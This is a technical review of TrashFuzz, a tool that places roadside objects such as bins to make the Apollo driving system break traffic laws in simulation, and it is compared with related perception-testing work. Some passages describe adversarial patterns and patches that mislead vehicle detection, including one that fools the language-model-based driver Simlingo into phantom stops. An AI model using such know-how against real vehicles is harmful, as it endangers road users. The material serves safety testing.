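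The clips save less time than their length suggests. A 10-second clip took about 30 seconds to simulate, partly because cars waited at traffic lights or got stuck. If a full TrashFuzz run takes a minute and a clip takes half that, 1,240 clips would take as long as 620 full runs. With seven objects, that would allow 155 rounds instead of 77.

Foresee would need changes before it could test roadside objects. It looks only for collisions and ranks moments by the movement of other road users, but a roadside object such as a bin doesn't move and may cause a violation without a collision. A version for object placement could look for moments when the perception system briefly reported the wrong colour for a traffic light, start the car shortly before that point, and move the objects that were in view.

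Restarting the drive partway through could also change the result. Foresee restores the vehicles' positions, but the paper doesn't describe restoring the driving system's memory. Apollo's traffic-light software uses earlier colours to correct uncertain readings, so a car that starts 5 seconds before the junction may read the light differently from one that has been approaching it for a minute. A tester would therefore have to run the full drive to confirm any violation found in a clip.

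## What the search found in Apollo and how far perception was to blame

TrashFuzz found layouts in which Apollo broke 15 of the 24 testable Chinese traffic laws. Sun and colleagues ran the searches on two desktop computers joined by an Ethernet cable, each with an Intel i7-10700K processor, an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and 32 GB of memory. The Linux machine presumably ran Apollo 7.0 and the Windows machine the LGSVL simulator. The researchers avoided background tasks that could slow the simulated drive.

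### Which laws Apollo broke

LawBreaker, the older tool with the genetic algorithm, found violations of 14 of the same 15 laws and no others. The table groups the laws by subject.

| Subject | Laws tested | Broken with TrashFuzz | Broken with LawBreaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic lights | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Turn signals and warning lights | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Speed limits | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Lane changes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
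| Overtaking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Priority | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversing, traffic jams, use of the horn | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 15 | 14 |

The traffic-light laws are the three parts of Article 38, on green, yellow and red lights, and five parts of Article 51. The one law that only TrashFuzz broke is among those five. A law counts as broken if even one drive violates one of its goals, so a difference of 15 to 14 could result from a single drive.

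Traffic-light laws account for seven of the total, or almost half. In most of these cases, according to Sun and colleagues, the car hesitated or failed to move off. Waiting too long at a green light breaks the formula for green lights whatever the reason, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean that Apollo misread the light.

The violation of the red-light law is also ambiguous, since it may have resulted from one of the two possible scoring flaws described earlier, which concern reported colours and right turns, rather than from a false green.

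The four laws on turn signals and warning lights have even less to do with perception. If perception mistakes a bin for a vehicle, Apollo might swerve, and it would break the law if it did so without signalling. The misperception would have caused the swerve, but the missing signal would be a separate fault in planning. Apollo might also break some of these laws on a street with no added objects.

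### Bins classified as pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles

Sun and colleagues sort the underlying problems into two groups. One group consists of misclassified objects. They recorded how Apollo's perception classified each of 15 objects:

| Object | Apollo's output |
| --- | --- |
| Grey, yellow, blue and red bins | Vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian; never ignored |
| Big bin | Vehicle; never ignored |
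| Two benches | Bicycle or vehicle, depending on the model; sometimes ignored |
| Shopping cart, warning stand, trash bag, bus stop pole, hydrant, three trees | Always ignored |

These results show which errors can happen, but not how often. A bin that Apollo classified as a pedestrian in one frame out of a thousand would get the same entry as one it misclassified in every frame.

Ignoring an object isn't necessarily a mistake. A car can safely pass a hydrant on the pavement without reporting it, but it would need to report a shopping cart that had rolled into the lane. Apollo never reported the trees as obstacles, yet an ignored tree can still affect the drive because it can hide a traffic light from the camera.

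Apollo also misidentified objects that stood close together. It sometimes merged neighbouring bins into one object, such as a vehicle, and sometimes reported a bin and the bench beside it as a single unknown object. Sun and colleagues found that such errors lasted for several frames and made Apollo hesitate or fail to proceed.

The 2024 preprint suggests that cities could regulate the shape and size of bins so that driving systems don't mistake them for pedestrians or vehicles from any angle. The experiment gives this idea limited support. Apollo misclassified bins of all four colours, so repainting them probably wouldn't help. It mistook the big bin for a vehicle but never for a pedestrian, so shape or size may affect which error occurs, but it misclassified all five bins.

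Perception is clearly responsible for the wrong labels, because the researchers read them from its output. It is harder to establish whether a particular wrong label caused a particular violation.

### A traffic light stuck on one colour

In the other group of problems, a few objects at particular positions along the route made Apollo misreport traffic lights for a long time. In some runs it reported red or yellow, and the car waited at the junction indefinitely, even though there was no red light and nobody else was there. In others it reported green whatever the true colour, which could send the car through a red light. Sun and colleagues don't say how often either error occurred, but their introduction mentions one scenario in which bins caused a false green.

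The paper attributes both errors to overload, with the objects keeping the perception system so busy that the traffic-light software produces abnormal output. It reports no measurements showing this, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

To show that the test environment didn't distort the results, the researchers report that Apollo's modules had an average latency below 0.1 seconds. If the traffic-light software was overloaded, its latency should have risen.

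Both statements can be true, because an average can hide short peaks. Suppose Apollo sends 400 traffic-light messages during a drive, 390 with a delay of 0.05 seconds and 10 with a delay of 1.5 seconds. The average delay is 0.086 seconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres during each of the long ones. Averaging across modules or runs could also hide one slow module or a few bad runs. The reported average is therefore consistent with overload but isn't evidence of it.

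The small number of objects is another problem for the explanation. The searches added at most seven, and a busy junction can have more cars and pedestrians than that. If seven bins were enough to overload Apollo, ordinary traffic should overload it regularly.

The dependence on position is also odd if the cause is overload, because computing load should depend mainly on how many objects the system has to process, and much less on where each one stands. Position strongly affects what the camera sees around the traffic light, so a false detection, a wrong match or a hidden light would explain the dependence at least as well as overload. Sun and colleagues may mean "overload" more loosely, for example that the objects produce too many candidate boxes in the image region, but then the computer's speed would not be the cause.

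Overload explains some stuck colours better than others. A delayed reading could keep a car waiting after a red light turns green, but it cannot explain why Apollo would report green when a tester has kept the light red throughout the approach.

The competing explanations predict different logs:

| Explanation | What the log of a failed run should contain | What should remove the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
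| Overload | Long delays or gaps between camera images and traffic-light messages | A faster computer |
| Wrong light | A matched box on a different traffic light | Switching off the other light |
| False detection | A matched box on something that isn't a light | Moving that object |
| Misread colour | A box on the correct light, with a high probability for the wrong colour | Changing what the camera sees in or around the box |
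| Outdated memory | A correct colour, followed by a long run of uncertain or missing readings | Moving whatever hides the light |

The quickest check is to repeat the layout on a computer with a much faster graphics card. Overload should then become rarer or disappear, but a colour network that misreads a clear image will still misread it. The two problems also need different fixes. Faster hardware or better scheduling would fix an overload, while a false detection needs new training data or a stricter match between the map and the image.

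### Comparing the two searches over 82 goals

The 82 violation goals allow a finer comparison of the tools than the number of laws violated. Sun and colleagues gave each tool four trials of 620 simulation runs for each number of objects from one to seven. The table gives the number of goals violated in each trial.

| Objects | LawBreaker, four trials | Average | TrashFuzz, four trials | Average |
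| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 23, 15, 19, 16 | 18.25 | 17, 22, 19, 21 | 19.75 |
| 6 | 15, 15, 13, 22 | 16.25 | 19, 16, 18, 21 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 13, 16, 14, 13 | 14 | 21, 16, 15, 20 | 18 |
| 4 | 17, 16, 13, 14 | 15 | 17, 15, 16, 14 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 14, 9, 14, 11 | 12 | 17, 16, 16, 14 | 15.75 |
| 2 | 11, 14, 11, 10 | 11.5 | 14, 15, 10, 13 | 13 |
| 1 | 12, 14, 10, 9 | 11.25 | 13, 11, 17, 12 | 13.25 |

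No single row is enough to show which search is better. For every number of objects, LawBreaker's best trial matched or beat TrashFuzz's worst, and with six or seven objects, a LawBreaker trial had the highest count. With four objects, the averages differ by only half a goal.

The seven rows are more convincing together. TrashFuzz has the higher average in all of them, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the two tools were equally likely to lead in each row. Over all 28 trials per tool, TrashFuzz averages 16.25 goals and LawBreaker 14.04. Given the spread between trials, the true advantage is probably between 1 and 3.5 goals out of 82.

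That is a modest gain for one guided search over another. Without a random search for comparison, it doesn't show how much the guidance contributes.

### Violations on a street without added objects

Apollo also violated goals when no objects were added to the street, averaging 7 over four trials (7, 9, 5 and 7). So about a third of the 19.75 goals violated with seven objects might not need any objects. The exact share depends on whether they are the same goals, which we can't tell from the totals.

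The difference between 7 goals with no objects and 13.25 with one may overstate the effect of a single object, because the trials without objects may have had fewer simulation runs. Sun and colleagues don't say how many runs each of those trials had. If each was a single drive, TrashFuzz had 620 times as many chances to record a violation.

This matters because Apollo doesn't drive the same way every time. Suppose Apollo has a 0.1% chance of violating a particular goal in any run, regardless of the objects. A single run would almost certainly show no violation of that goal, but the chance of at least one over 620 runs is 46%. If the chance per run is 1%, it is 99.8%. A fair baseline would simulate the street without added objects 620 times and count all the goals that Apollo violates.

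The increase in the averages from one object to seven is better evidence that the objects matter. TrashFuzz's average rises from 13.25 to 19.75 and LawBreaker's from 11.25 to 18.25, and extra runs can't explain this because the limit was 620 runs throughout. The increase still doesn't show that the objects had their effect by causing misperception, because a planner can also react badly to a bin that perception has located correctly.

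### What the Autoware test adds

For their smaller experiment with Autoware in CARLA, Sun and colleagues placed ten kinds of object at random locations along the car's path and varied their orientation.

Autoware sometimes classified a mailbox or a pine tree as a pedestrian, and a bench, a fence or a market stall as a vehicle, and at other times ignored these objects. It classified the trash bin as a pedestrian and, like Apollo, never ignored it. The Apollo experiment used different object models and a different simulator, so the results don't show which system recognizes a bin better. Apollo ignored all three trees in its experiment, for example, but they may not have resembled the pine in CARLA.

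The researchers didn't run the search on Autoware because, they explain, its architecture makes it difficult to connect the placement rules and the scoring by traffic laws. They plan to write the missing components. Later in the same discussion, they write that the experiment showed that layouts "generated by TrashFuzz" can cause classification errors in Autoware. Their description of the method doesn't support this, because the experiment used random locations along the car's path, which also might not satisfy the placement rules.

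The test supports the narrower conclusion that Apollo is not the only system that misclassifies roadside objects. It provides no evidence about traffic lights in Autoware, broken traffic laws or how well the search works on another system.

### Finding out which objects matter

To blame perception for a violation, a tester has to show that the objects caused a misperception and that the misperception caused the violation. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) explain why this is hard in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*. The system calls each module hundreds or thousands of times in a single drive, and every output influences what the sensors detect next. A standard debugging method for ordinary software compares which parts of the code ran in passing and failing tests. It works poorly here because every module runs in every drive, and it is hard to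 label each call as right or wrong.

The obvious starting point is to repeat the drive without the added objects. If the car still breaks the law, the objects weren't necessary. If it doesn't, the tester can look for the objects that matter by delta debugging, which Shaw and colleagues describe as rerunning a failed test with parts of its input removed. Suppose a layout with a bench, a yellow bin, a red bin and a tree makes the car stop at a green light:

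| Object removed | Result | What the tester does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bench | The car still stops | Leaves the bench out |
| Yellow bin | The car drives on | Puts the yellow bin back |
| Red bin | The car drives on | Puts the red bin back |
| Tree | The car still stops | Leaves the tree out |

Only the two bins remain, and both are necessary, perhaps because Apollo merges them into a vehicle.

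The tester has to leave an unnecessary object out before removing the next one. Suppose Apollo classifies both the red bin and the yellow bin as pedestrians, and one pedestrian is enough to stop the car. If the tester removed one bin at a time and always put it back, the car would stop every time, and neither bin would appear to matter. If the tester instead leaves the yellow bin out, the car still stops but drives on once the red bin is also removed, which shows that the red bin alone is enough to stop it.

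Each removal needs several repeats because runs vary. If a layout causes a violation in 60% of runs, a single lawful drive after removing a bin is weak evidence that the bin mattered, because 40% of drives are lawful even with the bin in place. If the bin made no difference, five lawful drives in a row would happen only 1% of the time. Repeating each removal five times for seven objects takes 35 runs, far fewer than the search's 620.

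### Correcting and copying the misperception

Removing objects shows that they contribute to a failure, but not that the failure was in perception. Even a correctly recognized object can stop a car. UC Irvine (2022) reported that boxes, bins and cones beside the road can make driverless cars halt abruptly, and the fault there was in planning.

To separate perception failures from planning or control failures, a tester can keep every object in place and replace perception's output with the true state of the scene from the simulator, including what each object is and which colour each light shows. If the car then obeys the law, the violation depended on a misperception. If it still breaks the law, planning or control is at fault.

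The replacement can also be partial. If correcting only the traffic-light colour removes the violation, the misclassified bins alone weren't enough to cause it. This test should be feasible with Apollo and LGSVL, because the LawBreaker experiments already took their obstacle data directly from the simulator.

Two things can spoil a rerun with corrected perception. If the tester switches off the neural networks, the computer has less work to do, so an overload would disappear along with the misperception. It is better to let the networks run and overwrite their output without changing its timing. The car may also reach the junction a few seconds earlier or later than in the original drive, when the traffic light is a different colour. The tester can avoid this by keeping the light at one colour or changing it when the car is a set distance from the junction.

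The reverse test reproduces the misperception on a street without the objects. If Apollo reported a red light as green for 36 time steps in the failed drive, the tester sets Apollo's traffic-light output to green for the same 36 steps with no bins present. If the car runs the red light again, the wrong colour alone was enough to cause the failure.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) used this kind of injection in 9,661 simulations, with six types of error, and ran another 8,695 without errors. They altered the information that passes from perception to planning and control, without modelling the sensor or network that might have produced the error. Their simulated cars crossed a junction with cross traffic and no traffic lights.

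Missed detections, blind regions, angular drift, phantom objects and delayed data all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Linear drift reduced the smallest distance to another vehicle but did not significantly increase collisions. So a tester who finds a misperception in the trace of a failed drive cannot assume it caused the failure.

The phantom objects resemble a bin that Apollo reports as a pedestrian, because in both cases the planner reacts to a road user who isn't there. Nascimento and colleagues note that some earlier error models start from the objects in the simulation, which makes it hard to add one that doesn't exist. The delayed-data result is relevant to the overload explanation because it shows that late information can be dangerous even if every label is correct. None of the six types changes a red light to green, so a tester would have to add that error.

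The following table compares these tests with what Sun and colleagues report.

| Test | What it can establish | In the TrashFuzz study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the layout | The violation wasn't a one-off | At least three times for each problem |
| Remove all objects | The objects contributed | Only totals for a street without objects |
| Remove objects one at a time | Which objects were necessary | Not reported |
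| Substitute true perception data | The misperception was necessary | Not reported |
| Inject the same error without the objects | The misperception was sufficient | Not reported |
| Log the delay of every message | Overload occurred at the critical moment | Only an average below 0.1 seconds |

The evidence that perception was to blame is therefore strongest when a perception error leads directly to the violation. If Apollo identifies a red light as green and drives through it, there is little reason to look for another cause of the crossing, although why it got the colour wrong remains open. The study shows no comparable link between what Apollo perceived and what it did when it broke the speed limit or failed to signal a turn.

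### How repeatable the findings are

Sun and colleagues write that they reproduced each identified issue at least three times, but they do not say how many attempts this took. An issue that recurred in three of three attempts would be much more consistent than one that recurred in three of thirty.

Even three violations in three repeat runs leave a lot of uncertainty, because a violation that occurs in only 37% of runs will still appear in all three about 5% of the time. Ten out of ten would raise this lower limit on the violation rate from 37% to 74%. The repeats do help filter out chance violations, a common problem in searches. Checking 82 goals in each of 620 runs gives more than 50,000 opportunities for one, so some layouts may look dangerous only because of a single unusual drive. A layout that fails again in new runs is less likely to be one of them.

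The test needs the same number of repeats without the objects. Three runs of each kind are not decisive, even if the car breaks the law in all three with the bins and in none without them. If the bins had no effect, three violations among six runs would still be split this way one time in 20. With violations in eight of ten runs with the bins and one of ten without, the corresponding probability is below 1%.

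In the four trials without objects, the count ranged from 5 to 9, which gives a rough idea of how much Apollo's behaviour varies by itself. If these trials used the same route and conditions, the variation came from timing or random elements in the simulation.

An overload would probably be less repeatable than most faults, because it depends on how busy the computer is at the time. A consistent error in the camera image is the more plausible explanation if the stuck traffic light appears in nearly every run of a layout, and timing is more plausible if it appears in one run out of five. The success rate for each layout would therefore have helped identify the cause as well as show how repeatable the failure was.

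### From the simulator to the road

The study includes no road test, so it does not measure how many of the misperceptions would occur with real cameras and real bins. Sun and colleagues argue that the scenarios are plausible in practice because they need only common objects and no special equipment. This shows that the scenarios would be easy to set up on a real street, but not that a car would make the same mistakes there.

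Misclassification depends on how the object looks to the sensors. A rendered bin has simpler surfaces and lighting than a real one, which may make it harder for a network trained on photographs to recognize. If so, the problem looks worse in simulation than it is on the road. But recognition can also be harder on a real street, with dirt, low sun and half-open lids that the 3D models don't have.

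Whether a layout overloads Apollo depends on the computer. In a car, Apollo would run on different hardware and share it with other programs, so a layout that overloads a desktop with an RTX 2080 Ti may have no effect there, and one that the desktop handles may cause an overload. If the traffic-light errors come from a false detection instead of overload, they depend on the image and the camera's position, and a small change in either could remove them.

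A road test should begin with the simplest layouts left after delta debugging. On a closed track, a tester could put two real bins and a traffic light in the same relative positions, drive past ten times with the bins and ten times without, and record only perception's output. The planner wouldn't need to control the car, so a false green wouldn't endanger anyone.

### An unsupported simulator and an old version of Apollo

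The original experiment is now hard to repeat. LG suspended development of LGSVL on 1 January 2022, more than two and a half years before the TrashFuzz preprint appeared, and planned no further fixes. The last release, 2021.3, needs an online service to download maps and vehicles and to start a simulation. LG promised to keep the service's website running until at least the end of June 2022 and had no plans to publish the service's source code.

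The simulator's code is still available under a licence that lets people modify and share it for non-commercial purposes. *SORA SVL*, a community project, has started a local replacement for the online service so that researchers can keep using the simulator. But LG will not fix any rendering faults that may have contributed to the misperceptions.

Apollo has changed as well. According to the project's official release notes (ApolloAuto, *Releases*), version 7.0 added a LiDAR detector and a camera detector for obstacles, and version 8.0 added three more detection models. Version 9.0 changed the default models, replacing CNNSeg with CenterPoint for LiDAR and the original YOLO with a combination of YOLOX and YOLO3D for cameras. This suggests that 7.0 still used the older networks by default, despite adding new ones. Sun and colleagues don't specify which networks they ran.

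The classification results for bins and benches may therefore no longer apply. Version 9.0 also lets developers train the models further on a small amount of their own labelled data, so a team that knows about the problem could add pictures of bins. The notes for 8.0 and 9.0 don't mention traffic-light recognition, so they are no evidence that Baidu has fixed the stuck colours.

Baidu launched version 10.0 on 4 December 2024 (Gabriella, 2024, *Baidu launches Apollo Open Platform 10.0 to advance autonomous driving development*). It uses a new foundation model for driving, which improves the core algorithms, according to *Baidu Apollo Open Platform upgraded to version 10.0* (Gopal, 2024). Its modules can also exchange data without copying them, which should reduce delays. If overload caused the stuck traffic lights, that change might make them rarer, but whether a false detection recurs would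 depend on the new networks. Baidu has since released version 11.0.

Apollo's developers also warn in the release notes for versions 6.0 to 9.0 that the published models are for research, and they discourage commercial use. Apollo 7.0 is therefore research software several versions old, and a failure in it doesn't establish that Baidu's driverless taxis would make the same mistake. To find out whether the problem persists, a tester would have to connect a newer version of Apollo to a maintained simulator, load comparable bins and replay the layouts that failed before starting a new search of another 620 runs.

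## Other ways of testing perception: altered objects, inserted objects and altered images

TrashFuzz changes which objects are placed where, without altering the objects themselves. Researchers have also searched for harmless objects that confuse the planner, changed how objects look, edited photographs of streets and added road users to simulated scenes. These methods find different faults, and some of them could help explain what went wrong in the Apollo runs.

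### Harmless objects that stop the planner

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) presents PlanFuzz, a tool that places ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles, near the road. It also adds vehicles and pedestrians that stay out of the car's way. A careful driver would ignore all of them, so a planner that stops or gives up a necessary lane change is being too cautious.

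The clearest example is a fault in Apollo 5.0, which the researchers confirmed was also present in version 6.0. To check whether a lane is blocked, the planner adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres around each stationary object and compares the remaining lane width with the car's width of 2.11 metres. It applies this margin even to objects outside the lane. If a box stands right beside each edge of a lane 2.7 metres wide, only 2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 metres remain. The planner then treats the empty lane as blocked, and on a single-lane road the car stops permanently.

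In this example, perception reports two boxes in their true positions outside the lane, so replacing its output with the true state of the scene would change nothing. The fault must therefore be in planning.

By the same arithmetic, boxes outside the lane can block it only if the lane is narrower than 2.91 metres. One box would not block a 2.7-metre lane, because it would leave 2.3 metres. TrashFuzz only requires bins to be off the road, so it can place one on each side of a narrow one-lane road. If Apollo 7.0 kept the old margin, TrashFuzz could therefore record a car that never moves off at a green light, even though perception had located both bins correctly.

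PlanFuzz also avoids a problem that limits TrashFuzz's search. A planner's decision is often just "drive" or "stop", so most changes to a layout have no visible effect. PlanFuzz reads the numbers that the planner compares on the way to its decision. In a simplified version of the lane example, with boxes on both sides:

| Gap between each box and the lane | Width left | Width left minus car width | Decision |
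| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 m | 2.5 m | 0.39 m | Drive |
| 0.2 m | 2.3 m | 0.19 m | Drive |
| 0.1 m | 2.1 m | −0.01 m | Stop |

The decision is the same in the first two rows, but the third column shows that the second layout is closer to a failure. A genetic algorithm keeps the layouts with the smallest distances and changes them further. If a change puts a box in the lane, PlanFuzz moves the box to the nearest permitted position. TrashFuzz instead discards layouts that break a rule.

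This guidance requires the planner's source code, and someone has to mark where in the code the planner decides to stop. One of the researchers, who knew the code well, did this in less than an hour with fewer than 50 lines.

The oracle is a rule that specifies a driving situation, limits on the added objects, and what the car should do. For example, if the car is following a lane and every added object is stationary and outside that lane, the car should keep driving. Wan and colleagues based these rules on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook.

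They tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, starting from 11,912 situations in eight kinds of driving scenario, and found nine faults. Eight can keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth causes an emergency stop. A manual check found no false alarms. When they replaced parts of the tool with simpler versions, the search took more than 3.5 times as long on average or missed faults.

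The search runs only the planner, but the researchers also reproduced three cases with simulation and sensor recordings from real vehicles. Wan, Shen and colleagues' companion paper, *Demo*, describes one simulated case in which Autoware stops sharply on a highway off-ramp because of two objects beside the road, and the vehicle behind runs into it.

There is less evidence from real roads. UC Irvine announced that the researchers had set up a course on the UCLA campus to test how driverless cars react to ordinary roadside objects. The announcement doesn't include the number of drives or stops, and the paper's abstract mentions only simulation and recordings from real vehicles. Those recordings may have come from the campus course, so the course doesn't establish that a car driving itself stopped for the boxes.

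Wan and colleagues also cite a video of a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspect a planning fault, but they had no official explanation.

### Objects that mislead LiDAR

Ordinary objects can also mislead perception through LiDAR. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 attack by Lou and colleagues that placed objects near parked vehicles. The driving system then drew the wrong bounding box around the parked vehicle, and the error spread through tracking to the prediction of where that vehicle would go.

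The attack resembles the way Apollo merged neighbouring bins into one object, except that the attacker chose the positions to produce a particular error. A tester could look for the same effect in TrashFuzz runs by checking whether Apollo reports that a bin is moving. Every object TrashFuzz places is stationary, so if Apollo kept reporting a speed for one, that would be a misperception, even if the car drove lawfully.

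### Changing how an object looks

A tester who can change an object's shape or surface has far more options than one who can only move it. In 2021, Cao and colleagues developed the first method for generating three-dimensional obstacles that fool both camera and LiDAR detection, according to *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Other researchers designed patches, which are printed patterns that cause a neural network to make a mistake the researchers chose. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier patches on clothing, billboards and the road.

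They argue that many such attacks fool a neural network but have little effect on the car, because a driving system combines information across several sensors and over time. Two papers from 2026 therefore look for errors that persist.

Ju and colleagues tested a fixed pattern on the body of a vehicle. As the self-driving car moves past, its cameras record the pattern from changing angles, and the software places the vehicle farther from its true position in each image. In one test, the average error grew from 0.18 to 0.37 to 0.70 metres over three images. Tracking software may discard a single jump as noise, but it can treat a steady shift as movement, so that the vehicle appears to be cutting in and the planner brakes.

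The researchers added the pattern digitally to 220 recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They tested three camera-based detection models, each followed by two combinations of tracking, prediction and planning software. An attack succeeded if the planner called for braking of at least 3 m/s² within the three images. In scenes they hadn't used to design the pattern, the average success rates were 55.3% and 62.2% for the two combinations, and the highest rate was 66.7%.

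The abstract gives a higher figure, 87.5%, but this is seven out of eight scenes, and the researchers used the same eight for both design and testing. The pattern also depended heavily on the detection model. On a model other than the one it was designed for, the error in the third image was at most 0.13 metres. An attacker would therefore need access to the model's internals or a better way to transfer the pattern between models.

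This was an open-loop test on recorded images, so the results show that a perception error can reach the planner, but not how the rest of the drive would go.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested complete drives in CARLA with Simlingo, a driving system that uses a language model to interpret camera images and then turns the model's text into driving commands. They removed the stop sign from a junction and added pedestrians on the pavement. The pedestrians wore a picture of a red flower, which they chose because it looks somewhat like a stop sign. The picture was either unaltered or contained a hidden patch, and in some runs two pedestrians each wore half of it. The table shows how often the car stopped completely for a stop sign that wasn't there.

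| Clothing | One pedestrian | Two standing | Two walking with the car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flower with patch | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Unaltered flower | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Plain | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Movement probably made a difference, because if it had no effect, a split as uneven as five stops against none would happen only about 3% of the time. Walking pedestrians stay in view longer, which gives the car more time to slow down.

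The effect of the patch is less certain. If clothing had no effect, a difference as large as five stops against one would occur about 14% of the time, and one as large as five against three about 65% of the time. Simlingo also reported stop signs at this junction when there were no pedestrians, about six times per run on average, so the street itself may have contributed to the error.

The unaltered flower matters for placement fuzzing because it is an ordinary picture that anyone might wear. On the separate detection model used to design the patch, the flower succeeded 0.66% of the time without the patch and 32.57% with it. A tester relying on that model would have dismissed the unaltered flower, yet the complete driving system stopped for it in three out of ten runs. TrashFuzz could include such pictures, without a designed pattern, by adding posters or printed vans to its object library.

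### Adding objects to photographs

The methods so far need a driving system or a model of how an object looks from different angles. A tester can also edit photographs of real streets, which avoids the artificial surfaces and lighting of a simulator. However, each edited photograph needs a correct answer to compare with the perception system's output, and people produce these answers slowly. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) cites an earlier project in which annotating one street image in detail took more than 90 minutes.

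They solve this by editing the photograph and its existing annotation together. The annotation gives each pixel a category, such as road, car or person. To add a car, their program takes one from another photograph, pastes it into the scene and changes the category of the covered pixels to "car". The inserted object and its position are known, so the edited annotation is the correct answer for the new image.

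Suppose the pasted car covers 2,000 pixels that used to be road. If a perception system still classifies 1,500 of them as road, it has missed most of the car. The annotation outside the car stays the same, so the test can also detect errors away from the car, for example if the system no longer recognizes a pedestrian across the street.

The method depends on realistic edits. A car that floats above the road or has its shadow on the wrong side might confuse a perception system, but no camera could have taken that picture. The program therefore checks the surroundings before each edit and chooses cars photographed from a similar angle and in similar light. It can add only things that annotators labelled in the original photographs, which limits the variety of tests. For example, the researchers wanted to add crashed vehicles, but their data had no such category.

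Their program can add cars and pedestrians to images and change the colour of cars. They used it to generate 150,000 images and test five perception systems, which made significant errors on some of the images. Annotating that many images by hand, at 90 minutes each, would take 225,000 hours. The program needs only a system's inputs and outputs. Its edits are random, not guided by a score, and the tests do not involve driving.

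Most driving systems also use sensors other than cameras. If a tester pastes a bin into the camera image but not into the LiDAR data, the laser beams appear to pass through it, and the system receives contradictory information that it would never get from a real bin. A fair test has to insert the same object into both, at the same distance and with the correct parts hidden. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes making consistent changes across several sensors as an unsolved problem and avoids it by using a simulator, as TrashFuzz does.

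### Changing the light and the weather

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, apply a similar idea to traffic lights. Their tool, TigAug, starts with a labelled photograph and makes one of twelve kinds of change:

| What changes | Changes | What the model should report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | Rain, snow, fog, lens flare | The same lights in the same states |
| Camera | Overexposure, underexposure, motion blur | The same lights in the same states |
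| Traffic lights | New colour, new position, extra lights, rotation, smaller size | Lights that have changed in the same way |

A metamorphic relation is the expected relation between two outputs. Suppose a model finds a red light in the original photograph. The model should still report red in the same place if TigAug adds fog, and should report green if TigAug turns the light green. To keep the edited light realistic, the tool also flips it so that the red lamp stays at the top.

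Checking only such a relation can miss errors. If the model fails to detect the light in both photographs, its outputs match and the relation holds. The experiments reduce this problem by also scoring each model against the labels of the original photographs.

Lu and colleagues tested four widely used detection models on two collections of photographs, one of them from California. They measured performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses traffic lights, reports lights that aren't there, gets their states wrong or draws inaccurate boxes. On average, the altered images reduced this score by 39.8%. YOLOv5's score fell from 0.615 to 0.422 on the Californian images. Rotating the lights and adding motion blur reduced scores the most, by an average of about 64% each, and fog reduced them by about 50%. In one rainy image, a model mistook a car's rear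 light for a traffic light.

The score combines missed lights with more dangerous errors such as a false green, so a drop of 39.8% doesn't measure how many red lights the models reported as green. The models also searched whole photographs, so some of the false lights they reported would lie outside Apollo's region of interest.

Some altered images were unfair tests. On average, reviewers judged 27.9% of the Californian images for each kind of change to be unnatural. Many of the unnatural snow and fog images hid the traffic light completely, so even a person couldn't have read it. The models still scored lower on the altered images after the researchers removed the unnatural ones, but the drop was smaller.

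The researchers then retrained the models with some of the altered images added to the original training data. On altered test images, the retrained models scored 67.5% higher on average than the original ones, and their scores on unaltered photographs stayed about the same. After training on all twelve kinds of change together, YOLOv5 scored 0.608 on the altered Californian images, almost as high as the original model's 0.615 on unaltered ones.

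The retrained models were tested on new photographs, altered in the same ways as the ones they were trained on. The results therefore show that a model can learn to cope with artificial fog, but not that it will cope with real fog or with a bin near the light. The same problem would arise if Baidu retrained Apollo on the layouts TrashFuzz found. To check that the fix works more widely, its engineers would have to keep some types of bin and some streets out of the training data and use them for testing.

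TigAug takes an average of 0.88 seconds to produce an image, so it could produce about 42,000 images in the roughly ten hours that 620 simulation runs might take, though the model would need extra time to process them. A tester could use the same kind of relation for roadside objects. For example, adding a bin to a photograph shouldn't change the reported colour of the traffic light unless the bin covers it.

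### Letting perception errors guide the search

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* presents SimsV, a tool that first searches for perception errors in short simulations and then runs some of the scenes for longer to see what the car does. SimsV is the closest comparison to TrashFuzz because both use Apollo 7.0 and LGSVL.

SimsV changes road users rather than roadside objects. It adds, removes, swaps, moves or turns vehicles, pedestrians and animals, or changes their speed, so it overlaps with traffic-behaviour search. After each five-second run, it uses about 50 sets of sensor data to compare the obstacles Apollo reported with those the simulator placed. It matches pedestrians only with pedestrians and vehicles only with vehicles, so an obstacle reported as the wrong type counts as an error.

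One version of SimsV's search is designed to increase the average number of obstacles that Apollo misses. Suppose a scene has two pedestrians, and Apollo misses one of them in 10 of the 50 sets of data, so the average is 10 / 50 = 0.2. If SimsV moves that pedestrian by a metre and Apollo now misses the pedestrian in 25 sets, the average rises to 0.5. SimsV keeps the new scene for further changes even if the car drove exactly as before, in which case TrashFuzz's law-based score would show no progress.

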